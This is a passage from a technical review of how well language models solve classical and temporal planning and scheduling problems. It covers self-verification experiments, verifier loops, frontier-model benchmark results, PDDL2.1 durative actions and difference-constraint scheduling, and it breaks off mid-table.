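Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, ran a broader version with 100 problems in each of four domains. The two new domains were the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and graph colouring, in which the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In one condition, GPT-4 received no criticism, only the same prompt repeatedly until a checking program accepted an answer. The table shows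 the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Same prompt, up to 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Same prompt, up to 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

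The abstract describes a "significant performance collapse with self-critique". This holds for three of the domains, but on Blocksworld GPT-4 improved by 15 points. Scores fell in those three mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and went on to worse ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery plans.

On Blocksworld, it accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones. That means it judged 82% of the plans correctly, but the paper reports 72%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Both percentages are well above the 40% of problems that GPT-4 solved with a single answer, though judging a plan is a different task from producing one.

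Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a reliable program to pick out a correct one, and that the content of the criticism hardly matters. Three of the domains support this, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Repeated guessing also had limits. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99.9% of the problems, but GPT-4 reached only 68%, so there were evidently many problems it kept getting wrong.

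Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues challenged the negative result about self-checking with a stricter prompt, which had the model look up each action's preconditions, verify that they held and write out the resulting state. The model judged each plan five times, with each judgment counted as a vote. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with an outside validator. On the Mystery problems, its score rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the validator.

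Much of the gain from self-checking came from the wording of the prompt. On problems with three to seven blocks, a single attempt solved roughly 56%, and self-checking with the detailed prompt raised this to 79.5%. Self-checking reached 64% without the step-by-step instructions and 57.5% with only a general request to verify the plan. These models checked plans fairly well when they wrote out each state but poorly when they judged the whole plan at once. Their most common remaining error was approving an invalid plan.

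### Pairing a model with a verifier

Since neither kind of model guarantees a correct plan, Kambhampati's group proposes LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and a set of critics checks it. Some critics check hard requirements, as VAL does for PDDL problems, while others judge style and may themselves be language models. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until every critic of the hard requirements accepts the plan. The resulting plan is correct as far as those critics can check. The loop can still fail to produce a plan, because the model may never suggest one that passes.

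In one test, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds with VAL to solve 50 problems per domain that it had already failed. It solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems, 70% of the Logistics problems and 10% of the Mystery problems. Kambhampati and colleagues, however, present these as overall results. If GPT-4 solves 34% of Blocksworld problems alone and 82% of the rest with VAL, the total is about 88%, which matches the 2023 self-checking experiment.

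The same method, with a verifier and at most seven rounds, raised o1-preview's score on the 110 larger Blocksworld problems from 23.6% to 98.2% and the cost from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, it raised the score from 12.7% to 43.6% and the cost from $43 to $203. o1-mini gained much less, reaching 10% on the larger Blocksworld problems.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a planner would solve most of these problems faster and more cheaply, but they argue that the combination is worthwhile for problems that nobody can easily write in a planner's formal language, or that need several critics with different expertise. Language models can also help a planner directly. LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan step by step, needed an average of 15.8 search steps on Blocksworld starting from an empty plan and 8.9 starting from GPT-4's plan. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans gave it no advantage.

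A verifier can only check a plan against the facts it is given. VAL reads the initial state from a problem file, so if the file puts the yellow block in the wrong place, VAL may approve a plan that fails on the real table. Kambhampati and colleagues recognise that real problems are often incompletely specified. In their design, the user fills the gaps once per problem, with the language model's help, before the loop of guessing and checking begins.

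## How well do models of 2025 and 2026 solve classical planning problems?

The strongest language models now solve about as many classical planning problems as the best planners, including problems far larger than PlanBench's. The main evidence is a study that Corrêa and colleagues first published in 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and have since extended with newer models and a stronger planner.

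### Problems of competition size

Corrêa and colleagues used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new problems for each domain, 360 in all, in the same size range as the competition's. The last column of the table gives the longest plan that the planner LAMA found, so it leaves out problems that LAMA did not solve.

| Domain | Task | Largest problem | Longest LAMA plan |
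|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 steps |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 284 children | 252 |
| Floortile | paint a floor in a given pattern | 899 tiles | 62 |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 1,438 |
| Rovers | collect samples, take images and transmit data | 29 rovers | 1,194 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked squares | 78 boxes | 860 |
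| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 21 |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 49 vehicles | 212 |

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, by comparison, have at most five blocks.

The prompt contained the PDDL files for the domain and the problem, a short checklist, and two solved examples. The examples came from two other domains, Gripper and Logistics, so they showed the answer format but, unlike PlanBench's worked example, gave the model no plan to adapt. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not run a planner or a search program of its own. VAL checked every plan.

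Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems (68%), the best planner 234 (65%) and GPT-5 205 (57%). Gemini and the best planner are roughly level, since the standard error on Gemini's score is about nine problems and its lead is only 11. The limits also differed. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory on a single processor core, while the models ran on their providers' hardware with no cap on answer length beyond the provider's default.

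### Where models win and lose

The first version of the study gives scores by domain for three models and LAMA, which stopped at the first valid plan. In the table, each model's first number is its score with the original names, and the second is its score with obfuscated names.

| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 / 12 | 21 / 28 | 19 / 3 |
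| Childsnack | 18 | 38 / 33 | 38 / 25 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 / 28 | 23 / 9 | 27 / 14 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 / 10 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 / 7 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 / 38 | 30 / 39 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 / 21 | 22 / 27 | 16 / 9 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 205 / 152 | 155 / 146 | 157 / 93 |

GPT-5 and LAMA are almost tied overall, but they solved very different problems. GPT-5 solved 50 more problems than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner combined, and 49 fewer in total across five of the other domains.

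LAMA probably does poorly in Childsnack and Spanner because it estimates a state's distance from the goal by assuming that actions never delete facts. In Spanner, the worker walks to the gate along a one-way path, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Under LAMA's assumption, one spanner can tighten every nut, so the estimate does not favor picking up a second, and the search keeps reaching the gate with too few. Similarly, gluten-free ingredients in Childsnack can run out if the planner uses them for children who do not need them. A simple strategy works in each domain, picking up every spanner on the way in Spanner and making the gluten-free sandwiches first in Childsnack. Models seem to work out these strategies from the rules. GPT-5 solved 38 of the 45 Spanner problems and 33 of the 45 Childsnack problems even when the names were random strings.

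Miconic also has a simple solution method, since a lift can fetch the passengers one at a time, yet all three models solved fewer of its problems than LAMA, which solved them all. Plan length is a likely reason. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each action right would complete a 21-step plan 98% of the time but a 1,438-step plan only 24% of the time. Models can now produce much longer plans than o1-preview, which seldom got past 28 steps. Some of the valid plans in the 2025 results have more than 500.

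Rovers may also be difficult because it has many rules. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of planning skills, uses a version of Rovers with 25 kinds of fact and nine kinds of action, compared with five and four in Blocksworld. GPT-5 solved 14 Rovers problems and LAMA solved 34.

### Obfuscated names and contamination

A high score means less if the test problems or their solutions were in the model's training text (contamination). Corrêa and colleagues generated new problems to make this unlikely, though they cannot rule out that some were already online. The training text may also include general advice about Blocksworld or Sokoban, so they tested models on obfuscated versions of all 360 problems too, with random strings as names.

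Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 problems, 6% fewer than before. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer. On PlanBench's much smaller Blocksworld problems, o1-preview had solved 62% fewer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's total also fell by only 6% with obfuscated names, but the model solved 23 more problems across Blocksworld, Rovers, Spanner and Transport, and 32 fewer across the other four domains. It also used far more reasoning tokens. The unfamiliar names may have led it to work through the rules more carefully, which would help in some domains but take too much work in others. Some of the change is also chance, because the model attempted each problem only once.

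Random names do not fully hide a domain, because the rules keep their structure. An action that needs an empty hand and a clear block looks much the same whatever its name is. Corrêa and colleagues therefore examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it had recognised four of the eight obfuscated domains. Its score held up on the other four too, so the recognition they detected cannot explain the result. But a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind its answer, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out, so a model could use a familiar pattern without naming it.

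Recognizing a problem as Blocksworld suggests a strategy, but the model still has to work out a correct sequence of moves for hundreds of particular blocks. According to the retrieval argument of 2024, models should fail on problems with unfamiliar names and interfering actions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of such problems at competition size.

### Lower scores on smaller problems

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025, since revised) tested newer models, and its results seem to point the other way. It ran PlanBench's own system on models available between June and September 2026, using five sets of 100 problems from Blocksworld, Logistics, Elevator and Satellite and four kinds of prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote valid plans 54% of the time, GPT 6 Sol 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 41%. Optimal plans for these problems average only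 9.5 actions, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on them than on Corrêa and colleagues' much larger problems.

The prompts probably explain much of the gap. Averaged over the eight models in the study, four of them small open ones, PDDL prompts with one example produced valid plans 58% of the time, compared with 23% for English prompts with an example and 16% for English prompts without one. Corrêa and colleagues used only PDDL. Armony and colleagues also discarded 5,479 of 16,000 attempts because the model gave no output, ran out of time or wrote something their program could not read as a plan.

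The Satellite results look especially odd, because 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable but only 39% reached the goal. A model that satisfies nearly every precondition and then misses the goal on a short problem may have misunderstood the goal. Armony and colleagues conclude that they found no clear evidence of models keeping track of the state. That may be true of the small models, but it is hard to reconcile with GPT 6 Sol's 97%.

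Their most interesting experiment tested what kind of mistake models make. They took invalid plans, shifted the actions round in a cycle, consistently swapped the names of objects, and kept the actions that matched a planner's solution. If a model copies a familiar plan but puts in the wrong blocks, these changes should often repair it. For problems with two-step solutions in Logistics and three-block Blocksworld, the changes raised the proportion of valid plans by 27.6% for models of 2025 and by 11.1% for models of 2026. For six-step solutions, the gains were 13.5% and zero. The newer models' mistakes look less like badly adapted copies, although models that fail less often also leave fewer plans to repair.

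### Component skills

Other benchmarks test the skills a planner uses one at a time. The original ACPBench covered seven of these skills in 13 domains, with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o averaged 78.4% and o1-preview 87.3%. Because multiple-choice questions list the candidate answers, a model doesn't have to find them itself. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked open questions, added an eighth skill and provided a program to check the answers for each skill.

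One question describes a ferry that can carry a single car. The ferry is at location 0 with car 2 on board, and 19 other cars are at two locations. The model has to list every action that is possible now. The only two are unloading car 2 and sailing to location 1. An answer scores zero if it includes loading another car or leaves out sailing.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 15 models.

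| Skill | GPT-4o | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say what an action changes | 78 | 89 | 77 | 79 |
| Name an action on a shortest route to the goal | 55 | 80 | 36 | 78 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32 | 66 | 24 | 68 |
| Name a fact that every plan must make true | 29 | 56 | 20 | 49 |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 54 | 46 | 52 | 5 |
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | 62 | 26 | 53 | 70 |
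| List every action possible now | 25 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Kokel and colleagues report that, with a few exceptions, all the models they tested score below 65%, and conclude that even frontier models are far from reasoning reliably about planning. The best model overall was o1-preview from 2024, and the newest were OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models from August 2025. They did not test GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

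DeepSeek R1 wrote valid plans for 157 (44%) of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, but on the other test it listed the possible actions correctly only 5% of the time. Several differences between the tests account for this gap.

The limit on answer length may be the most important factor. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT-OSS models, and a reasoning model can use those up before it reaches an answer. DeepSeek V3, the non-reasoning model on which R1 is based, scored 21% on listing the possible actions, four times R1's score. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0% on that question but 78% on choosing a good next action, which would be hard to do without some idea of which actions were possible.

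Scoring rules also affect the results. o1-preview's score for listing actions rises from 44% to 57% when partly correct lists earn credit. When o1-preview wrongly identified the first impossible action, it was off by exactly one position 86% of the time. The benchmark counts positions from zero, so the fifth action is number 4. Many of these errors look like mistakes in numbering rather than planning, though counting from one cannot explain all of them, because o1-preview missed in both directions.

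A higher token limit does not remove the difficulty. Huang and colleagues ran the same questions on open models in 2026 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, found the first impossible action 93% of the time, but it listed all possible actions only 39% of the time and named an action that can never become possible only 7% of the time. Its score on naming an unreachable fact rose from 55% to 70% when the prompt included a complete, computed list of reachable facts. It scored 35% when it had to write its own program to compute the reachable facts, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly.

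To write a plan, a model needs only one possible and useful action at each step, not a list of every possible action. A planner needs the complete list because it searches systematically, and a missing action may be the only way to the goal. A model can therefore write many valid plans and still be a poor component for a planner. Neither Kokel and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on these questions, so it is unknown whether it would also do badly.

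### Cost, guarantees and optimal plans

LAMA needs one processor core. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The 2025 experiments cost Corrêa and colleagues about $9 for DeepSeek R1 and $100 for GPT-5. If the $100 covers both versions of the 360 problems, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents a problem, a third of what o1-preview cost on PlanBench's tiny problems. Models have become cheaper to use, but a planner still costs orders of magnitude less to run.

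Gemini 3.1 Pro also can't guarantee that its plans are correct, as a planner can, and about a third of its attempts failed, so somebody has to check each plan. Models are especially unreliable when no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 problems described in English, ten of them impossible, under nine different prompting methods and agent designs. The best combination solved 78% of the solvable problems when it had to write the whole plan in advance. Across all 1,800 runs, the models recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible cases, though they almost never called a solvable problem impossible. The four included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best models of 2026 may do better. Some planners can prove that a problem has no solution.

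Optimal planning is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test it. They accepted any valid plan, and a model can produce one in Blocksworld without search by putting every block on the table and rebuilding, which takes at most four actions per block (1,908 for 477 blocks). This requires long and accurate bookkeeping, whereas finding the shortest plan requires working out which blocks can stay where they are and in what order to move the rest. The next-action questions in ACPBench Hard come closest to testing this, because an answer is correct only if it lies on a shortest plan. o1-preview answered 80% of them correctly. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would choose ten such actions in a row correctly only 11% of the time.

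Corrêa and colleagues also left out problems with numerical quantities, such as fuel or money, and problems in which actions take time.

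## What changes in a planning problem when actions take time?

In a classical problem, a planner only has to choose the actions and their order. Once actions take time, two of them can overlap, a condition may have to stay true for hours, and a deadline can rule out a plan that would otherwise reach the goal. A temporal planner therefore also has to decide when to carry out each action (Umbrico, 2019, *Timeline-Based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty*).

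### Durative actions

These problems are usually written in PDDL2.1, an extension of PDDL that Fox and Long (2003) developed for the 2002 planning competition. Its main addition is the durative action, which has a duration and a time label on each of its conditions and effects. A condition may have to hold at the start of the action, at its end, or throughout ("over all" in PDDL2.1). In the basic version, effects happen only at the start or the end.

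The standard example is a person in a dark cellar who has to mend fuses by the light of a match. Grand, Pellier and Fiorino (2021), in *TempAMLSI*, print a PDDL version of the mending action. With slightly different names, it looks like this:

```
(:durative-action mend
  :parameters (?f ?m)
  :duration (= ?duration 2)
  :condition (and (over all (lit ?m)) (at start (hand-free)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (hand-free)))
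               (at end (hand-free)) (at end (mended ?f))))
```

Mending a fuse takes two units of time. It requires a free hand at the start and a lit match throughout. The hand is busy until the end, when the fuse is mended and the hand becomes free again. Lighting the match is a second durative action, which produces light at its start and removes it at its end.

The time labels can slightly change when an action is allowed. In Fox and Long's example of a crane loading a truck, the truck must be at the loading place at the start and throughout, but there is no requirement at the end. "Throughout" leaves out the two end points, so the truck may drive off at the exact moment loading finishes. If there were also an "at end" condition, the truck would have to leave slightly later.

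To define when such a plan is valid, Fox and Long convert it into a plan with instantaneous actions. Each durative action becomes one action for its start and one for its end. Checks halfway between neighbouring events test the conditions that must hold throughout an action. Suppose someone lights a match at time 1, it burns for 5 units, and they mend a fuse from 1.5 to 3.5. The events are then at 1, 1.5, 3.5 and 6. Light is checked once during the mending, at 2.5, and the plan passes. If the match burned for only 1 unit, it would go out at 2, and light would be checked at 1.75 and 2.75. The second check would fail, so the plan would be invalid.

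Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule also forbids an action from relying on a fact at the instant another action changes it. If action B needs the result of action A, B has to start slightly after A ends. Haslum points out in *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search* that plans from the planner TP4 need small gaps before a PDDL2.1 validator will accept them, so they take slightly longer to execute. The examples below ignore these gaps.

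### Start times and makespan

Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues (2007), in *When is Temporal Planning Really Temporal?*, define a temporal plan as a set of steps, each with an action and a start time. If a step starts at time t and its action lasts d, the plan's makespan is

M = max(t + d) − min(t)

A plan's makespan is its latest finishing time minus its earliest start time. If the plan starts at time 0, the makespan is the latest finishing time.

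Suppose task A takes 2 hours, task B takes 3 and task C takes 2, and neither B nor C can start until A has finished. Each task occupies one worker for its whole duration.

| Task | Hours needed | One worker | Two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| B | 3 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| C | 2 | 5–7 | 2–4 |
| Makespan | | 7 | 5 |

One worker needs 7 hours, the sum of the durations. With two workers, the minimum is the length of the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another. The chain from A to B takes 5 hours and the chain from A to C takes 4, so no schedule can be shorter than 5 hours, however many workers there are. Doing C faster would not help, because C already has an hour of slack and can start at any time from hour 2 to hour 3 without delaying the end. Doing B an hour faster would reduce the makespan to 4 hours, but speeding up B further would gain nothing, because the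 chain from A to C also takes 4 hours.

The amount of work sets another limit, since w workers cannot finish sooner than the total hours divided by w:

M ≥ max(longest chain, total hours / w)

For the three tasks, this gives 7 hours with one worker and 5 with two, and the schedules in the table achieve both. The limit cannot always be reached. For example, two workers with three unrelated 2-hour tasks have a limit of 3 hours, but they need 4 if tasks cannot be split. When workers or machines are scarce, a planner may therefore have to compare many possible schedules.

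### Ordering and deadlines as difference constraints

A program can check the timing of a plan without trying out schedules one by one. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, write such requirements as limits on the difference between two times:

xⱼ − xᵢ ≤ c

Let a, b and c be the start times of the three tasks, z the time at which work may begin, and D a deadline in hours after z. The requirements then become five difference constraints:

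- a − b ≤ −2 (B starts at least 2 hours after A)
- a − c ≤ −2 (C starts at least 2 hours after A)
- z − a ≤ 0 (A does not start before z)
- b − z ≤ D − 3 (B, which takes 3 hours, finishes by the deadline)
- c − z ≤ D − 2 (C, which takes 2 hours, finishes by the deadline)

Dechter and colleagues turn the constraints into a graph. Each time becomes a point, and each constraint xⱼ − xᵢ ≤ c becomes an arrow from xᵢ to xⱼ with length c. The constraints contradict one another exactly when some loop of arrows has a negative total length. If we add up the constraints around a loop, each time appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left side is zero, and the loop's length must be at least zero for the constraints to hold.

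With a deadline of 4 hours, the loop from z to b to a and back to z has length 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. Adding the constraints along this loop gives 0 ≤ −1, so no schedule exists. B has to start by hour 1 to finish in time but cannot start before hour 2. With a deadline of D hours, the loop has length D − 5, so the earliest possible deadline is 5 hours, which agrees with the longest chain. The shortest paths in the same graph give the earliest and latest time for each start. With a 5-hour deadline, A has to start at 0, B at 2, and C between 2 and 3.

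Standard shortest-path algorithms do all this quickly, even for large plans. The problem is harder with a single worker, because B and C cannot overlap but either may come first. The requirement is b − c ≤ −3 or c − b ≤ −2, which no single difference constraint can express. One method is to check each order separately. With a 5-hour deadline, both orders produce a loop of length −2, so one worker cannot meet the deadline. Thirty such pairs of tasks would allow more than a billion combinations of orders, though a good program can rule out many of them at once.

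### When actions have to overlap

Doing B and C at the same time saves two hours, but they could also be done one after the other. In the cellar, the actions must overlap because the person needs the match's light to mend the fuse. Mending has to start after the match is lit and finish before it goes out. Cushing and colleagues call this required concurrency. A problem has it if it can be solved and every solution contains overlapping actions.

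The durations of overlapping actions also have to fit together. Grand and colleagues give a plan that lights a match at 0, then starts mending one fuse at 0.5 and another at 2.6, finishing at 4.6. This works if the match burns for 5 units. Mending a third fuse would bring the total mending time to 6 units, so the problem would have no solution with one hand and one match.

Proving that a temporal problem has no solution is harder than checking a plan, because the proof may be exponentially long. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) translate a temporal problem into a network of automata with clocks, search it with an existing program, and check the resulting proof with a second program that has been formally proved correct. They also prove their translation correct, because an error there could make a solvable problem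 look unsolvable.

Cushing and colleagues traced required concurrency to actions whose conditions and effects fall at different times. If each action's conditions and effects all fall at a single moment, a planner can stretch out any overlapping plan until the actions run one after another, with those moments in the same order. This does not work for the match, because its light appears at the start of the action and disappears at the end, and the mending has to happen in between. Without such gaps, a temporal problem is essentially a classical one, since a planner can find a sequence of actions first and overlap them afterwards to save time.

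Many planners used this shortcut, and the competitions did not expose its weakness. In *Evaluating Temporal Planning Domains*, Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues examined every temporal domain from the 2002, 2004 and 2006 competitions. After they corrected some modelling errors, none required concurrency. The winner in 2004 and 2006, SGPlan, used the shortcut.

Other successful planners considered starting an action only at certain moments, typically when another action begins or ends. This can miss the only solution. For example, suppose a delivery takes 4 hours and needs an open door when it arrives, and a guard can hold the door open only once, for 2 hours. The guard has to open it between hours 2 and 4, when no other action begins or ends, so a planner that considers only hours 0 and 4 finds no plan.

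A deadline can make a problem require overlap that would otherwise only save time. With a 5-hour deadline, every valid plan for the three tasks overlaps B and C. Cushing and colleagues excluded deadlines and outside events from their definition because almost every domain would otherwise count as requiring concurrency. In the match problem, by contrast, no amount of extra time makes a one-at-a-time plan possible.

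### Three meanings of "temporal"

Papers on planning use "temporal" for at least three things, and a problem can have any of them without the others.

The three-task schedule and the match both involve **durations**. These determine how long a plan takes and which actions can overlap, but the answer is the same whether work starts on Monday or Thursday.

**Calendar constraints** tie a plan to a clock or a date, such as an office's opening hours. Suppose task C takes place in an office that closes at noon. If work starts at nine, A finishes at eleven and C would end at one, so no schedule is valid. If work starts at eight, C runs from ten to noon, which just fits.

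Difference constraints can represent clock times if every time is measured from a fixed point. Dechter and colleagues give the example of two commuters, with times measured from 7:00. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20 and drove for 30 to 40 minutes. Fred spent 40 to 50 minutes in a carpool and arrived between 8:00 and 8:10. John arrived 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home. Together, these facts imply that Fred left between 7:20 and 7:30.

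When time passes during planning, the planner's own speed can also matter. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) measures the timing of outside events from the moment planning begins, so searching for a plan leaves less time to act. The system it describes may therefore start acting before it has a complete plan.

**Rules about order** restrict the sequence of states a plan passes through, as LexiCon's rules do. They need no numbers and can apply to instantaneous actions, so a classical problem can include them. *FAPE* (Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that can combine them with clock times, such as a requirement that a truck be at a certain dock from time 400 until time 500.

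### Durations are still given

Adding durations to a problem does not create anything for the planner to find out. The problem file states that mending takes 2 units, just as it lists which fuses need mending. PDDL2.1 also allows a range of durations, as in Fox and Long's match that burns for less than 5 units. But the planner chooses the duration within that range, for instance by putting the match out early, so the range does not make the duration uncertain.

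Difference constraints treat ranges the same way. Suppose B takes between 3 and 4 hours and the deadline is 5 hours. The constraints are consistent because they are satisfied if B takes 3 hours, but if B takes 4, the work ends an hour late. Umbrico explains that the basic method assumes the planner decides the time of every event, and that a separate extension handles events whose timing the planner doesn't control. Even with the extension, the planner has to know the possible range.

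In practice, a manager who needs to know how long B will take might ask the worker or check how long the last similar job took. In PDDL2.1, the file already gives the duration, so asking would be pointless, just as looking into a room is in a classical problem.

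## Can language models work out a schedule from a complete description?

Since 2024, several benchmarks have tested language models on durations, calendar constraints and ordering rules. Models now solve most of the small scheduling problems, but their scores fall steeply when a problem has dozens of steps or many rules.

### Overlapping steps and free calendars

Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) introduced AsyncHow in *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*. Its problems come from wikiHow, a website of everyday instructions. Each problem lists the steps of an activity, how long they take and which steps must wait for others, and the model must find the shortest total time. Any number of steps can run at once, so the answer is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps.

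One problem is about making breakfast. Cracking the eggs and whisking them take 3 minutes each. Heating the pan takes 5 minutes and adding butter 10 seconds. Pouring the eggs into the pan takes 10 seconds and can start only after both the whisking and the butter are done. Scrambling then takes 10 minutes and plating 10 seconds. The eggs are ready to pour after 360 seconds and the pan after 310, so breakfast takes 360 + 10 + 600 + 10 = 980 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash listed every dependency correctly but answered 930, because it followed the chain of steps that starts with heating the pan.

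In 2024, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 did badly on AsyncHow unless the prompt illustrated how to solve such problems, and their scores dropped sharply on complex ones. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 35B, on 320 AsyncHow problems. On average, they found the right total time for 94.4% of the problems. Each problem has only about six steps, so the test covers only small schedules.

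*NATURAL PLAN* (2024) has three scheduling tasks: finding a time when several people can meet, planning a day of meetings with friends in different places, and planning a trip through several cities with direct flights. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) ran 50 problems of each kind three times. The table shows the percentage solved.

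| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 98.4 |

The gap on trip planning probably has more to do with a counting rule than with planning. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) includes a problem about an 18-day trip to six cities. The stays are 5 days each in Bucharest, Split and Dublin, 4 in Tallinn, and 2 each in Prague and Budapest. These add up to 23 days, so they fit into 18 only if each of the five flight days counts as a day in both cities. With that rule, one solution is Tallinn on days 1–4, Prague 4–5, Budapest 5–6, Bucharest 6–10, Dublin 10–14 and Split 14–18. The problem doesn't state the rule, but a reader can infer it by adding up the stays. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a flight day only for the city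 of departure, so their answers were marked wrong against the answer key.

Some of the calendar problems have several valid answers, but the answer key accepts only one. A second model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers against the key, and its scores for the same set of answers varied by up to 12 percentage points between runs. For the same calendar problems, the prompt in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) states that several times may fit and asks for one. A validator such as VAL avoids both the single-answer key and the variation in grading.

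### A schedule for two people

*TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Temporal Constraint-based Planning, a benchmark that combines durations with calendars. Each of its 600 problems is a dialogue between two people planning a project with three tasks. Half of the projects fit into a day and half into a week. The dialogues contain six kinds of constraint, and the model has to give the earliest hour or date when the whole project can be finished.

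| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Task duration | Task A takes two days |
| Task dependency | Task B starts only after task A is finished |
| Break between tasks | A person needs at least two days between tasks |
| Break after work | After four hours of work, a person rests for an hour |
| General availability | A person works from 11:00 to 19:00, with a lunch break |
| Specific unavailability | A person is away next Wednesday |

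A program first generates a bare version of each problem by sampling constraints and finds the answer by exhaustive search, which is easy with so few tasks. There are 2³ = 8 ways to divide three tasks between two people. If every task starts on the hour, there are 24³ = 13,824 combinations of starting times in a day, which makes about 110,000 candidate schedules.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each bare version into a conversation about a realistic project, with invented names and reasons for the constraints. The same model compared the 600 conversations with the originals and flagged 43 as different, which the researchers corrected by hand. Five doctoral students then solved ten problems each, and their answers matched the answer key on all 50.

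One of the printed problems is about analysing a web series. Choosing an episode takes 2 hours. Then someone has to collect comments from YouTube and someone, possibly the same person, has to collect comments from Reddit. Each of these tasks takes an hour. Work can start at midnight GMT on 17 December 2014. Sarah and Michael live in different time zones, so the first step in solving the problem is to convert their hours.

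| | Sarah | Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Local working hours | 11:00–19:00 (GMT+10) | 9:00–17:00 (GMT−5) |
| Working hours in GMT | 01:00–09:00 | 14:00–22:00 |
| Lunch in GMT | 05:00–06:00 | 18:00–20:00 |
| Break needed between tasks | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Sarah can choose the episode from 01:00 to 03:00, take her break until 06:00, and collect one set of comments by 07:00. She could not start a third task before 10:00, and by then she has stopped work, so Michael has to do the last task. He can start it at 14:00 and finish at 15:00. No schedule is faster, because only Sarah works before 14:00 and she can fit in only two tasks.

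Gemini 2.5 Flash found this answer when given the bare version. When given the conversation, it assigned all three tasks to Sarah, who had to leave the last one until the next morning, and it answered 02:00 on 18 December.

### Scores on TCP

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for random guessing and four models. (The running text of the paper swaps the overall scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

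| Model | One-day projects | One-week projects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
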